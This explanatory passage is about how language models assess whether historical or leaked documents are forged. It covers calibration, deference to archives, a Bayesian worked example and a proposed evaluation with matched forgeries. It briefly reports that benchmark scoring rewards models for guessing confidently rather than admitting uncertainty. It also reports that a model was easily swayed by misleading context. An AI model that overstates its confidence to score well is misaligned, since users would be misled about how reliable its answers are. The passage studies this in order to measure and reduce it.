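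Developers rarely publish the figures that would reveal such a bias. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no measure of calibration in public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They also describe how the later stages of training can make calibration worse. Most benchmarks score both "I don't know" and a wrong answer as zero, so a model that guesses confidently gets a higher score than one that admits uncertainty.

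### Authorities or direct evidence

If a model's own judgment is unreliable, developers could have it defer to established authorities. Archivists and specialists can examine things a model can't, such as the original document and the files around it. A forger can also write a document specifically to persuade a model, but would find it harder to persuade an archivist who holds the original. A popular model's mistake also reaches far more people than one historian's.

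Models can also be misled about facts they know. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) chose 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. After they added misleading context, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. A model this easily misled shouldn't overrule an archive because of an argument in its prompt.

There is a case for weighing evidence directly, because authorities can be wrong, as they were for centuries when they accepted the Donation of Constantine as real. Some authorities are also parties to the dispute, such as a ministry that a leaked memo accuses of misconduct. On new events, the relevant authority may not have commented yet.

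Deference also assumes that the authority really issued the statement, and the possibility of forgery puts that in doubt. Meta AI in effect deferred to Le Point, a respected magazine, when it repeated a claim from a video forged in the magazine's name.

Much of the disagreement disappears if a model treats an official verdict as evidence and asks how likely that verdict would be if the document were genuine. The ministry's denial would change the odds very little, for the same reason as the official denial of the Majestic 12 papers. Now suppose that an independent archive rejects 95% of the forgeries it examines and 2% of the genuine documents. If a document had an even chance of being genuine, rejection by the archive would lower that to about

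0.02 / (0.02 + 0.95) ≈ 2%

A model should normally follow such a verdict. Strong evidence could outweigh it, especially a contradiction that anyone can verify. In that case, the model should tell the user that it disagrees with the archive and why. If the archive has published its reasons, the model can check whether its objections apply to the document in question.

The problem is harder when authorities disagree, or when people dispute which bodies count as authorities. The model can express its uncertainty as a probability, but it should also report the disagreement, since a user may have good reasons to trust one side more.

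### Measuring judgment about provenance

The test proposed earlier, with matched forgeries and genuine documents, could also measure calibration if the model gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. The genuine documents would have to be obscure enough that the model can't have memorised scholars' verdicts on them.

The researchers would vary the share of genuine documents and tell the model what it is. A well-calibrated model should adjust its answers by the odds formula. Suppose that it gives a document an 80% chance of being authentic when half the set is genuine, which means that it finds the evidence four times as likely for an authentic document as for a forged one. Its answers for the same document should then be:

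| Share of the set that is genuine | Probability for the same document |
|---|---|
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 90% | 97% |

A model that answers 80% every time isn't adjusting for how common forgeries are. In other runs, the researchers would not tell the model what share of the documents are forged, because a user with a strange letter doesn't know that either.

The same documents should appear both alone and among other sources, since Pradhan and Goley found that models behave very differently in the two settings. Some prompts should contain pressure that isn't evidence, such as a user's unexplained remark that a document looks fake. The model's stated probability should hardly change in response to such pressure, but it should change a good deal when the prompt adds a real archival finding.

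The test would need about 300 documents, 60 for each of five levels of probability, and historians would have to write or verify all of them. Even then the check would be rough, because among 60 documents that a model rates as 80% likely to be authentic, chance alone can shift the proportion that are authentic by about 10 percentage points in either direction.

The results should include the Brier score, a measure of how well the model separates forged documents from genuine ones, and the harm that errors cause users like the editor and the pharmacist, who act at different probabilities. They should also show errors separately for each kind of document. An overall average could hide that a model handles government memos well but rejects most genuine personal letters, just as overall accuracy would have hidden the bias against entertainment news.
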